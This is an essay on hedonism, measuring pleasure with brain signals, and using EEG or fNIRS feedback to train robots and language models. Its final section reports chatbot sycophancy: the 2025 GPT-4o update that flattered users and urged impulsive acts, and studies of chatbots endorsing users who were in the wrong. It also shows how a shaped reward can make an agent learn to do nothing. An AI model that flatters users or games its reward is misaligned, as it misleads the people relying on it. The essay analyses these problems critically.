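The philosopher Roger Crisp offers a purer test of hedonism than Nozick's by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. In the other, she only has the experience of doing and being these things, because she spends her life in an experience machine. Hedonists have to say the two lives are equally good for her, and most people disagree. An index that measured only her pleasure would give both lives the same score.

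Crisp is sympathetic to hedonism and does not think it is refuted by people's belief that real achievements improve a life. He suggests that people value accomplishment because doing so helped their ancestors, who survived by hunting, building and raising children. People also tend to get more pleasure when they care about something other than pleasure. They would therefore hold this belief about achievements whether or not it was true.

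This is a reasonable explanation of the belief, but a similar one applies to the belief that pleasure is good, since animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants. A hedonist needs to explain why only one of the two beliefs is suspect. She can say that people know pleasure is good by feeling it, whereas they only judge that achievement is good. This is plausible for someone in severe pain, who hardly needs a theory to know that the pain is bad, but it does not show that nothing besides pleasure is good.

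Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a different explanation. The real novelist and scientist benefits other people, while her counterpart in the machine benefits nobody, so readers may be judging that the real life is morally better and mistaking this for a judgement that it is better for her.

### Pleasures that rest on deceit

Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version of the story, he has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain and he never finds out. A perfect pleasure index would give the same reading in both versions.

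De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply works less well here, because we can easily imagine the deceived man doing just as much for other people in both versions. A hedonist could say instead that readers cannot help imagining the day he discovers the truth, or that they are angry at the people who deceive him. Both reactions are natural, but many people still think he lacks the love he wants for himself.

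Fred Feldman has proposed truth-adjusted hedonism, in which a pleasure adds more to welfare if what the person is pleased about is true. Suppose a false pleasure counts half as much as a true one. A man who takes 10 units of pleasure in his family's love then gains 10 units of welfare if they love him and 5 if they don't. Anyone assessing his welfare would need to know about his family as well as his brain, so even some hedonists could not infer welfare from a brain scan alone.

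### Contentment in deprivation

Amartya Sen objects to pleasure as a standard of welfare because people who are poor or dominated for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. This makes their lives bearable, but a measure of pleasure or satisfied desire may then show little wrong. Philosophers call desires formed in this way adaptive preferences.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although Sen had good reason to think the women were at least as deprived. The survey asked about health, not pleasure, but the women's answers suggest how far people can adjust to a bad situation.

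An accurate brain index would help interpret such answers. The widows may have felt unwell but learned not to say so, in which case the index would show suffering that the survey missed. Or they may really have stopped minding. Sen's argument counts against hedonism only in the second case.

Even then, hedonists have a partial answer. A contented widow might have enjoyed life far more with better food and more freedom, so by their standard deprivation may have harmed her greatly even though her present reading is above zero. But sometimes people seem to adapt almost completely. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients and healthy people to rate their mood repeatedly during their daily lives, and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Most people would still say that kidney failure had made the patients' lives worse, because they had less energy and had to organise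 their weeks around treatment.

Sen proposed judging how well people's lives go partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. This standard would count the patients' lost freedom as a loss even if it didn't affect their mood. But someone has to decide which capabilities matter and how much, and they may get it wrong.

Adaptation is as much a problem for economists who judge welfare by choice, since a woman who has learned to expect little may also choose little. It affects desire theories too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that would replace a person's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as the desire to watch television. John Rawls objected that theories that recommend such a pill treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty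 or attachment for greater overall satisfaction.

### What makes an experience pleasant

The argument for a neural index also depends on the premise that brain activity determines pleasure. In *The Story of a Brain*, Zuboff imagines a man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can cause any pattern of nerve firing, and with it any experience his nervous system could have. Most neuroscientists would naturally assume this is possible in principle. The scientists later separate the brain's cells and make each fire on schedule independently of the others, which makes it much less obvious that anyone is having an experience. Supporters of the premise must therefore decide whether the firing is enough or whether the cells also have to affect one another.

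Even if the premise is true, there may be no single kind of brain activity that all pleasures share. That depends partly on what pleasure is. A hot bath, a good joke and the moment when a crossword clue makes sense are all pleasant, but they feel very different.

Some philosophers think that different pleasures share a felt quality. Crisp compares it to colour, since red and blue look different but are both colours. Kagan suggests comparing it to loudness, since a violin and a drum can be equally loud. If pleasantness is like this, a single brain process might produce it, and researchers could hope to find that process.

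Others think that no such quality exists, and that an experience is pleasant if the person having it favours it for its own sake at the time. On this view, her attitude to the bath, the joke and the crossword is what they have in common. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century hedonist, came close to this view when he looked for a feeling common to pleasant experiences and found only that people apprehend them as desirable.

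On the attitude view, a marker of pleasure would have to track whether a person favours an experience. A marker of the sensation alone could not be enough, because a runner may welcome the ache in her legs during a race and hate the same ache in bed. Favouring might consist of several things, such as wanting the experience to continue, being glad of it or finding it worthwhile, and the brain may produce these in different ways. This makes a single marker less likely, though still possible if one circuit represents the favouring of many kinds of experience.

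The view also brings pleasure closer to desire. It is still consistent with the experiments in which dopamine made rats want sugar more without increasing their liking reactions. Those rats were pursuing food they didn't yet have, whereas favouring is an attitude to an experience that is already happening. The wanting signal in those experiments would be a poor measure of pleasure on either view.

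Brain scans are unlikely to settle whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude. Some patients who take morphine say their pain is as strong as before but no longer bothers them. If some brain activity fell in all such patients, one philosopher could say it tracked an unpleasant quality that had gone, and another could say it tracked the patients' dislike of the pain. The existing brain signature of pleasure responds to both sweet drinks and funny cartoons. This is weak evidence that pleasures have something in common in the brain, but it does not show whether what they share is a feeling or an attitude.

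### Government use of a brain index

People may object to a neural index because they reject hedonism, doubt that a scan can measure pleasure, or distrust whoever would use the scan. These objections are easy to confuse, and Bernheim's story of the malevolent authority can prompt at least two of them at once.

A hedonist with a perfect index of pleasure could still oppose letting a government use it. If officials had to raise the average reading, sedatives or reassuring lies might be cheaper than better housing. The hedonist could object that this would reduce pleasure over a lifetime, for example because people who feel fine stop demanding repairs. Governments would also have to scan people, some of whom would refuse, and citizens would find it hard to dispute an official number for their own feelings. The dangers of letting officials overrule addicts' choices apply here too.

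A brain measure can still be useful to someone who rejects hedonism. A person who thinks that friendship and knowledge matter in themselves could welcome an accurate measure of pain.

### Uses that do not require hedonism

Pain relief is the clearest example, because nearly every theory of welfare treats pain as bad. A hedonist counts relief directly, a desire theorist counts it because patients want the pain to stop, and most objective lists include freedom from pain or something similar. A doctor could use an accurate measure to find out which of two drugs left a patient in less pain without having to choose between these theories.

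A doctor with an accurate brain reading of a patient's pain would still need to know what else the patient cares about. A dying woman may accept some pain so that she can stay awake and talk to her children. Her doctor could learn from the reading how much pain she is in, but not how much morphine she would want.

For patients who cannot speak, even an imperfect measure might be useful if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a painkiller does 10 units of good if the patient is in pain, and its side effects do 2 units of harm whether or not she is. If the probability of pain is p, treatment is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 2, or p is above 20 per cent. A brain reading that raised the probability from 15 to 30 per cent would therefore justify treatment, even though she would probably not be in pain. This assumes that the reading is informative in such patients, which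 is hard to check.

Accurate readings would not settle every decision about such patients. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should prevail because they reflected her view of what made her life as a whole good. Others give more weight to the life she now enjoys. A brain index could confirm that Margo enjoyed her days, but it could not show which view is right.

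A brain measure could also be used to assess one component of welfare. If two hospital wards offer the same treatment, privacy and visiting hours, but patients in one are less miserable, that ward is better for them on almost any theory of welfare. Jamison's proposal to use brain data alongside choices and surveys is consistent with this use. Fumagalli argues in *(F)utility Exposed* that neural measures cannot directly inform welfare analysis, but they don't have to do so here, because the analyst adds a judgement about how much pleasure matters. That judgement becomes difficult when the happier ward also has stricter rules, because the analyst has to weigh pleasure against freedom and the brain measure covers only pleasure.

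### When a steady choice conflicts with the index

Bernheim's case, in which a steady choice contradicts the index, should be judged differently under different theories of welfare. Suppose a woman always chooses to care for her ill father at home, but the index shows her own life would be more pleasant if he moved into a care home.

If we define welfare by choice, as Bernheim prefers, caring for him at home is better for her. But she may be doing it for his sake. Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing an option they expect to be worse for themselves. If she is acting from commitment, her choice is not evidence about her own welfare, even though it is steady and well informed.

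On a desire theory, her welfare depends on what she wants for her own life. If she wants to be a daughter who looks after her father, and still chooses to care for him after seeing the readings, she is better off doing so. If she wants only for him to be comfortable, a desire theorist may say that her choice benefits him but leaves her worse off. An objective-list theorist could count the relationship as good for her even on days when she doesn't enjoy it, but could also count the friendships and rest she gives up as losses.

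A hedonist would say that the daughter would be better off if her father moved, provided that the readings covered the rest of her life, including any guilt she felt after he died. The hedonist need not conclude that she should move him, because her father's pleasure matters too and she may have good moral reasons to accept a less pleasant life.

With an imperfect index, even a hedonist might side with her choice. Suppose that steady choices identify the more pleasant option 80 per cent of the time and the index does so 65 per cent of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that neither option was more likely to begin with. When they disagree, the probability that the choice is right is:

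(0.8 × 0.35) / (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.68

If the index were right 95 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.17. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for a woman who acts from duty, because she isn't trying to choose the more pleasant option. Repeating the choice would not make it more reliable if the same motive or mistake caused it each time.

Bernheim would assume that the index missed something about her welfare. If so, it may have missed some of her feelings, which would be a fault in the measurement. Or it may have measured all her feelings correctly but left out other things that make her life good, in which case hedonism is false. But if what matters to her is her father's comfort, the index may have missed nothing about her own welfare.

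## What brain signals have trained AI systems to do

Most engineers who train machines on brain signals have used the brain's reaction to a mistake. Others have tried to decode from brain signals how well a program is playing a game, whether a sentence is positive, or whether someone is satisfied with a picture.

### The response to a mistake

When people notice an error, their own or a machine's, the voltage at the scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential. It is small compared with the rest of the EEG signal, so they train a decoder to detect it, using recordings made after correct and incorrect actions. The decoder estimates the probability that a new recording contains one.

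In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that a similar response to people's own errors occurs when a dip in dopamine activity reaches the anterior cingulate cortex. If they are right, the signal is related to a negative prediction error, which makes it suitable for training a machine that learns by trial and error. The signal doesn't reliably show what the observer feels, since someone who notices a robot drop a cup may be annoyed, amused or indifferent.

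In 2010 Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues described how to train a robot with rewards taken from an observer's EEG. Later work, including *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), used such signals to speed up learning, mostly in navigation and other tasks with simple movements.

The usual method is reward shaping, in which engineers add an extra reward to the one the task provides. A robot arm that earns a reward only when it finishes a job may flail for a long time before it earns anything. An observer can see much earlier that a movement is wrong. In the simplest version, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight, α, times the decoded probability, p, that the observer saw a mistake:

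reward = task reward − αp

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a version centred on 0.5, so that a decoder with no idea either way adds nothing:

reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

Suppose the arm swings towards an obstacle without touching it, so the task reward is 0. The decoder gives a probability of 0.8 that the observer saw a mistake, and α is 0.3. The arm receives a total reward of 0 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.09. If it had swung away from the obstacle and the probability had been 0.2, it would have received +0.09. Without the observer, both movements would have received 0, so the arm would have learned nothing from the difference between them.

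A fairly inaccurate decoder can still be useful. If it always outputs 0.8 or 0.2 and is right 70 per cent of the time, a bad movement receives an average reward of −0.036 and a good one +0.036. Random decoding errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, but systematic errors are more harmful. For example, if the decoder classifies surprise at any sudden movement as an error signal, the arm will learn to move slowly.

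Shaping, which means adding an extra reward, can change which behaviour is best as well as how fast the agent learns it. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best behaviour stays the same if the extra reward has the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), where Φ is any score for states and γ is the discount factor. A reward based on an observer's reactions generally doesn't have this form.

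Suppose the arm can either take 20 awkward-looking steps, each with p = 0.7, to finish a job worth 1, or stay still for 20 steps, each with p = 0.4.

| Weight, α | Total for finishing the job | Total for staying still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

With the larger weight, the arm does best by never trying.

### A simulated arm and recorded observers

Kim, Shin and Jang tested their version on a simulated arm with seven joints that had to pick up an object from a cluttered table and carry it to a goal. The task itself gave a reward for success and penalties for collisions, and each arm trained for 250,000 steps.

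The brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, so none of them watched the simulated arm. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings, then ran recordings through it while the arm learned. They call some decoders only moderately accurate but give no figures. The table compares the arm's results at different weights.

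| Weight, α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight on the brain signal seems to help, and a large one seems to make the arm too cautious, as in the example of staying still. But the success rates vary by about 40 percentage points either way, so the differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but their own figures show more collisions at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal.

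They then used the best weight, 0.3, with all 12 decoders and repeated each run five times. With nearly every decoder, the arm learned faster than with the task reward alone.

The source of the arm's training signal is less clear. The people recorded had never seen the arm, so someone had to decide which recording to pair with each movement. The paper does not explain how this was done. If the researchers paired bad movements with recordings of people seeing errors, the simulator had already identified the bad movements, and the brain data only passed on that information with noise added. The result would still show that a noisy error signal can speed up learning, but not that a person watching the arm could provide one.

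The comparison is also with an arm that received little feedback of any kind. An observer who pressed a key at each mistake might have taught it faster.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

A machine can learn from an error signal that something went wrong, but not what to change. KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced in September 2026 that it and Microsoft Research Asia had developed a way to separate two kinds of error. Xin Xu and colleagues had published the work a month earlier in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* as *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*.

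Suppose a thirsty person wants a robot to bring her water. If it hands her cup to someone else, it has misunderstood her goal, which the team associates with a reward prediction error in her brain. If it brings a bottle when she expected a cup, it has understood her goal but used an unexpected method, which the team associates with a state prediction error. In a common formula, this second error is 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened. If she gave a cup a 90 per cent chance and a bottle 10 per cent, a cup produces an error of 0.1 and a bottle an error of 0.9.

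In one study, researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks. They found different patterns when the system pursued the wrong goal, used an unexpected method, or did both, and they trained a decoder to tell these patterns apart. Their proposed system searches again for what the person wants after a goal error, but keeps the goal and changes its actions after a method error.

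In simulations, this system adapted faster to sudden changes in a person's goal than systems that used only one kind of error or only the person's visible behaviour. The announcement does not give the number of people recorded or the decoder's accuracy, and it does not mention a comparison with a system that users correct by speaking.

A state prediction error measures surprise, whether welcome or unwelcome. If the robot finds a quicker way to fetch the water than the person expected, her brain may produce the same signal. A system that treats every such signal as disapproval would give up the better method.

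### Judging an agent's performance from blood flow

fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen through the skull, is less sensitive to movement than EEG and may be better suited to long sessions. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used it to record activity at the front of the brain in 25 people, two of whom they later excluded from the analysis. The participants watched or controlled an agent in three simple tasks: a robot that picks up and places a block, a lunar lander, and the game *Flappy Bird*.

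When people were only watching, the agent started each attempt by playing well, but the researchers could then switch it to worse actions for the rest of the attempt. In *Flappy Bird*, for instance, a good agent often cleared at least 15 pipes, while the worst often cleared five or fewer. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the quality of play from stretches of brain activity that usually lasted five to seven seconds.

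The classifiers had an average F1 score of 67 per cent when they had to tell good play from worse play, and 46 per cent with three levels of performance. F1 combines two figures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct, and R is the share of bad stretches that it catches. The reported score of 67 per cent is impressive only if guessing would have scored much lower. If half the stretches were bad, calling every stretch bad would give P = 0.5 and R = 1, and so an F1 of 67 per cent for bad stretches, but an average F1 of only 33 per cent over good and bad stretches.

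The classifiers worked less well on new people. Fine-tuning them on a small amount of a new person's data raised the average F1 score by 17 per cent when classifying two levels and 41 per cent when classifying three, so each user would probably need a calibration session.

Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used these predictions to train an agent. The blood-flow response lags by five to seven seconds, so an agent that learned from the predictions would have to work out which earlier action the observer disliked. If it acted ten times a second, it would have taken at least 50 more actions by the time the response arrived.

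The labels also came from the agent's actions rather than the observers' opinions, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that a lander had crashed, regardless of how the observer felt about it.

### Positive sentences and the people who read them

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings and comparisons of their answers, which take time and attention to collect. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) asked whether the EEG of someone who is only reading could provide the comparisons instead. They describe their work as the first test of replacing ordinary ratings with EEG feedback when tuning a language model.

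They used existing recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence already had a label, and the researchers treated every positive sentence as "preferred" to every neutral or negative one. They trained a decoder, built on the language model Llama 3, to give the preferred sentence in a pair the higher score. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

log(1 + e^−m)

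Here m is the preferred sentence's score minus the other's. The quantity is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to about 0.13 when the preferred sentence scores 2 higher.

The decoder received the words of each sentence as well as the EEG. This matters because a language model can often judge from the words alone whether a review is positive. The table shows how often each version of the decoder picked the right sentence.

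| What the decoder received | Llama 3 | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG therefore added between two and four percentage points. The comparison with noise suggests that the improvement wasn't just caused by giving the decoder more numbers. But random noise differs from EEG in many ways, so a better comparison would give the decoder real EEG from a different sentence. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) separately examines whether EEG improves a prediction and whether the improvement depends on matching each recording to the right case.

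It also points out that an average improvement does not mean EEG helps every time. Suppose a system gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and EEG raises it to 0.8, while in another case EEG lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. By a common measure, −log(probability), the error falls by 0.29 in the first case and rises by 0.41 in the second, even though the system would pick the right answer in both cases with or without EEG. A system that used EEG only when it helped would do better than one that always used it.

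Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to tune GPT-2-large, an older and fairly small language model, to write positive film reviews. They used direct preference optimisation, which minimises the same quantity as before with a different m:

m = β × (log change in probability of preferred text − log change in probability of other text)

Each change is the text's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original one, and β is a constant. Tuning therefore makes the preferred sentences relatively more likely.

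The researchers tuned three copies of the model on the same 506 pairs, one using human ratings, one using the text-only decoder and one using the EEG decoder. Another language model judged which copy wrote more positive reviews. The copy tuned with the EEG decoder beat the original model and did about as well as the other two copies, or slightly better. Tuning on more pairs made the model's reviews more positive still, even when the prompt was negative. For example, given the start of a complaint about a 77-minute film, the model generated a question about whether we really need one, followed by "Absolutely!"

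This shows that decisions made partly from EEG can tune a language model. It is weaker evidence that EEG can replace human ratings, because the decoder got most of its accuracy from the text and had to be trained on labelled examples. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that the method may not work with larger models or on more open-ended tasks.

The word "preferred" is also misleading, because the participants read one sentence at a time to work out its sentiment and were not asked which sentence they liked better. Even if a reader enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film more than bland praise for a good one, this decoder would learn to favour the praise.

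*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) gives another reason to wonder how much EEG can add. The researchers found a direction in language models' internal activity that represents valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is. EEG from 123 people watching emotional videos tracked each video's position along this direction. The researchers then tried 25 ways of using the direction to help train EEG decoders. None improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it.

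That experiment used language models to teach EEG decoders and did not test the reverse. But if EEG and the text mostly contain the same information about valence, a language model may learn little from EEG that it could not learn from the text.

### Satisfaction with generated pictures

A system can also respond to brain signals without retraining. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), the user looks at a picture made by an image generator, and a decoder estimates from her EEG the probability that she is satisfied. If it is below 50 per cent, another AI model criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new one. This repeats until the decoder detects satisfaction or the system reaches its limit.

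To train the decoder, the researchers recorded ten healthy young adults, each of whom judged 130 pictures as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They excluded pictures that a participant judged differently the second time. The best decoder, which others had already trained on a large collection of EEG recordings, was correct 80.68 per cent of the time. This accuracy would be less impressive if the test pictures had also been used in training, because the decoder might then have identified the picture instead of the viewer's satisfaction. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem in their work with snacks.

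All seven image generators produced more satisfactory pictures after refinement than on the first attempt. But the researchers compared the final pictures only with the first ones, so the extra attempts may explain much of the improvement.

The third column of the table shows the estimated result if the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, the system can try again up to five times, and each new picture is no more likely to satisfy than the first.

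| Image generator | Satisfactory at first | With new attempts alone | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 88% | 92% |

Most of the gain for GPT-4o Image could come from drawing more pictures and stopping at a good one. A user who could reject every bad picture would almost always get a good one within five new attempts. For Stable Diffusion XL, the rewritten prompts probably mattered more. The EEG only had to signal when to stop, and a button would do this better for anyone able to press one.

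The system is meant for people who can't press a button, such as those with advanced motor neurone disease. Even an imperfect signal could be valuable to them. But Zhang and colleagues tested only healthy people, and they trained the decoder on EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before each participant pressed a button to give a judgement. Without a button press, the system would need another way to determine which stretch of EEG to decode.

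Satisfaction is closer to pleasure than error is, but here it partly meant that a picture matched its prompt. One prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, so a viewer could be satisfied that the numbers were right without enjoying the picture.

### Reinforcement learning from the human brain

Maël Donoso of the Swiss company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies proposes a much wider use of brain data. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should add it to the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. These models learn mostly from what people have written, said or rated. He suggests that brain recordings contain information about people's thinking and values that never appears in their behaviour.

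One of his methods, "reinforcement learning from human brain", extends RLHF. A developer would adjust a chatbot to increase the average value of:

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt and y is the chatbot's answer. The reward r comes from a model of people's ratings, as in ordinary RLHF. The last term, also standard, keeps π, the probability that the chatbot gives the answer, from moving too far from π₀, the probability under an earlier version. The new term, B, is computed from activity in brain regions involved in valuation, such as the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. The weight α determines how much B counts.

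When ratings and brain activity favour different answers, the value of α determines which one the chatbot learns to favour. Suppose one answer has a rating reward of 2.0 and a brain score of 0.2, and another has 1.8 and 0.8. Without the last term, the totals are 2.02 and 1.88 if α is 0.1, so the chatbot learns to favour the first answer. If α is 0.5, the totals are 2.10 and 2.20, so it learns to favour the second.

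A chatbot produces far more answers during training than anyone could read in a scanner. Reading 50,000 answers at 30 seconds each would take more than 400 hours. Donoso suggests training another model to predict B from the prompt and the answer, so the chatbot would mostly learn from predictions of brain activity.

He says brain signals could also be used to give more weight to ratings that people seemed sure of, and to count signs of negative feeling against an answer. Adding EEG headsets to existing rating sessions would be a cheap way to start. He also proposes "chain of thought from human brain", which involves recording people while they reason. A brain signal suggesting that a step is unreliable would lower that step's score and prompt the model to consider another.

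Donoso's paper is theoretical and tests neither method, and he says that both would need dedicated experiments. Nobody has yet shown that activity in these regions adds any information to ratings of a chatbot's answers, or that a model can predict that activity for answers unlike those in its training data. The number of people researchers would have to scan is also unknown.

The evidence he cites is strongest for perception and language, where brain data from as few as six or eight people improved models for specific tasks. He considers the amount of research on valuation low. He mentions Zhang and colleagues' interface as possible early evidence for his approach, but they did not retrain a model or record activity in the deep brain regions he wants to use.

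His choice of regions also raises the problem of reverse inference, because activity in them is not specific to pleasure. A positive B might therefore reward answers that attract or surprise readers, even if readers don't enjoy them.

### What the signals added

The table compares the work on training or steering AI systems. Its last column shows whether the brain signal improved on ordinary feedback, such as a rating, a key press or a spoken correction.

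| Work | Signal | Quantity decoded | What learned or changed | Gain over ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | EEG | Noticing an error | A simulated robot arm | Not tested; often better than the task reward alone |
| KAIST | EEG | Wrong goal or unexpected method | A simulated agent | None reported over explicit correction; faster than using visible behaviour alone |
| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS | Quality of an agent's play | Nothing yet | Not tested |
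| Harada and Oseki | EEG with text | Positive sentiment of a sentence | GPT-2-large | About level with human ratings |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG | Satisfaction with a picture | The prompt, with the image generator unchanged | Not tested; better than the first picture |
| Donoso | fMRI, EEG or others | Valuation, confidence and other states | Nothing yet | Not tested |

None of these studies trained an AI system on felt pleasure. The valence study comes closest, but it linked EEG to the emotional content of videos and trained only the decoders.

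To train a system on pleasure, researchers would first need to build a decoder that predicts from brain signals how much people say they enjoy something, and show that it responds to enjoyment rather than excitement, surprise or approval. They could then train one system on the decoder's output and another on the same people's ratings, and ask new users which system they enjoyed more. EEG would miss the deep brain regions that the fMRI signature of pleasure covers, but using that signature would require each person to lie in a scanner while the system learned.

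## Whether AI should be trained to produce pleasure

Nobody has yet trained an AI system on felt pleasure, but there is a simple argument that developers should. Chatbots and social media feeds learn from ratings, clicks and viewing time, which record what people approve of or choose. People sometimes approve of or choose things that are bad for them, and a system trained on their behaviour will learn to supply those things. A brain signal of liking would show what people enjoy regardless of what they click on, so a system trained on it would avoid this problem.

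Few people would dispute the claim about what ratings and clicks record, although Zhu points out that engineers often treat the reward in such training as a stand-in for the user's welfare. The other two claims, that choices and ratings lead systems astray and that a signal of liking would not, need evidence.

### When people reward the wrong answers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them without good reason.

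OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

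OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode isn't a controlled experiment. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already found more direct evidence in 2023, when they showed that human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes ranked a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The chatbots also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The forum thought this was wrong, but a chatbot replied that the person had done their best.

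In an experiment reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers 9 per cent higher. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it does not show how many quarrels lasted longer as a result. It does show that people can give higher ratings to advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship.

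The problem may be getting worse. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news report by Vladimir Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time. In the study, the tendency to agree with users grew, while nearly half of the known weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

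Exact figures for sycophancy deserve some caution. Researchers often measure it by objecting to a chatbot's answer and counting how often the chatbot gives in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that this count depends heavily on how the objection is worded. When the objection named a particular answer instead of only asking whether the model was sure, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds that models with similar scores can fail for different reasons. One model mostly gave in on questions it could not answer reliably anyway, while another gave in even when it could answer correctly.

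Clicks and viewing time have a different weakness, since people may keep watching without thinking it worthwhile. In a 2022 model of this by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, a user has an impulsive side, which continues whenever the next item appeals to it, and a deliberate side, which gets to decide only when the item does not.

Suppose each video is worth 0.5 to a woman on reflection, but the time it takes is worth 0.6 to her. If each video leads her to watch another with probability p, she watches 1 / (1 − p) videos on average. With p at 0.5, she watches two and loses 0.2. If the developer finds videos that raise p to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 1, so her viewing time and her loss both increase fivefold. She might delete the app on Monday and reinstall it on Friday, so her choices conflict like those of Bernheim's drinker.

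There is some evidence that real feeds behave like this. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking in 2023 with a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile, and people did not prefer its political posts to those in the chronological feed.

### Whether people also enjoy flattery

Compulsive scrolling is the strongest argument for training AI on a brain signal of liking. If a woman keeps watching videos because she wants the next one, though she hardly enjoys any of them, a system trained on her viewing time will show her more, while one trained on her enjoyment will not. In a 2018 experiment that suggests such cases exist, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The participants reported slightly higher well-being, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

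Flattery is a much harder case, because people probably like it. Nobody seems to have recorded a user's brain activity while a chatbot flattered them. Cheng and colleagues asked people about quality, trust and whether they would return, which are closer to approval and wanting than to pleasure. But according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, people may appreciate, at least in the moment, a chatbot that makes them feel better about a wrong choice. Keiji Izuma and colleagues found in 2008 that learning that others thought well of them activated some of the same parts of people's striatum as winning money. The striatum also responds to wanting, so this does not prove that praise is pleasant, and people's own experience of compliments is better evidence that it is.

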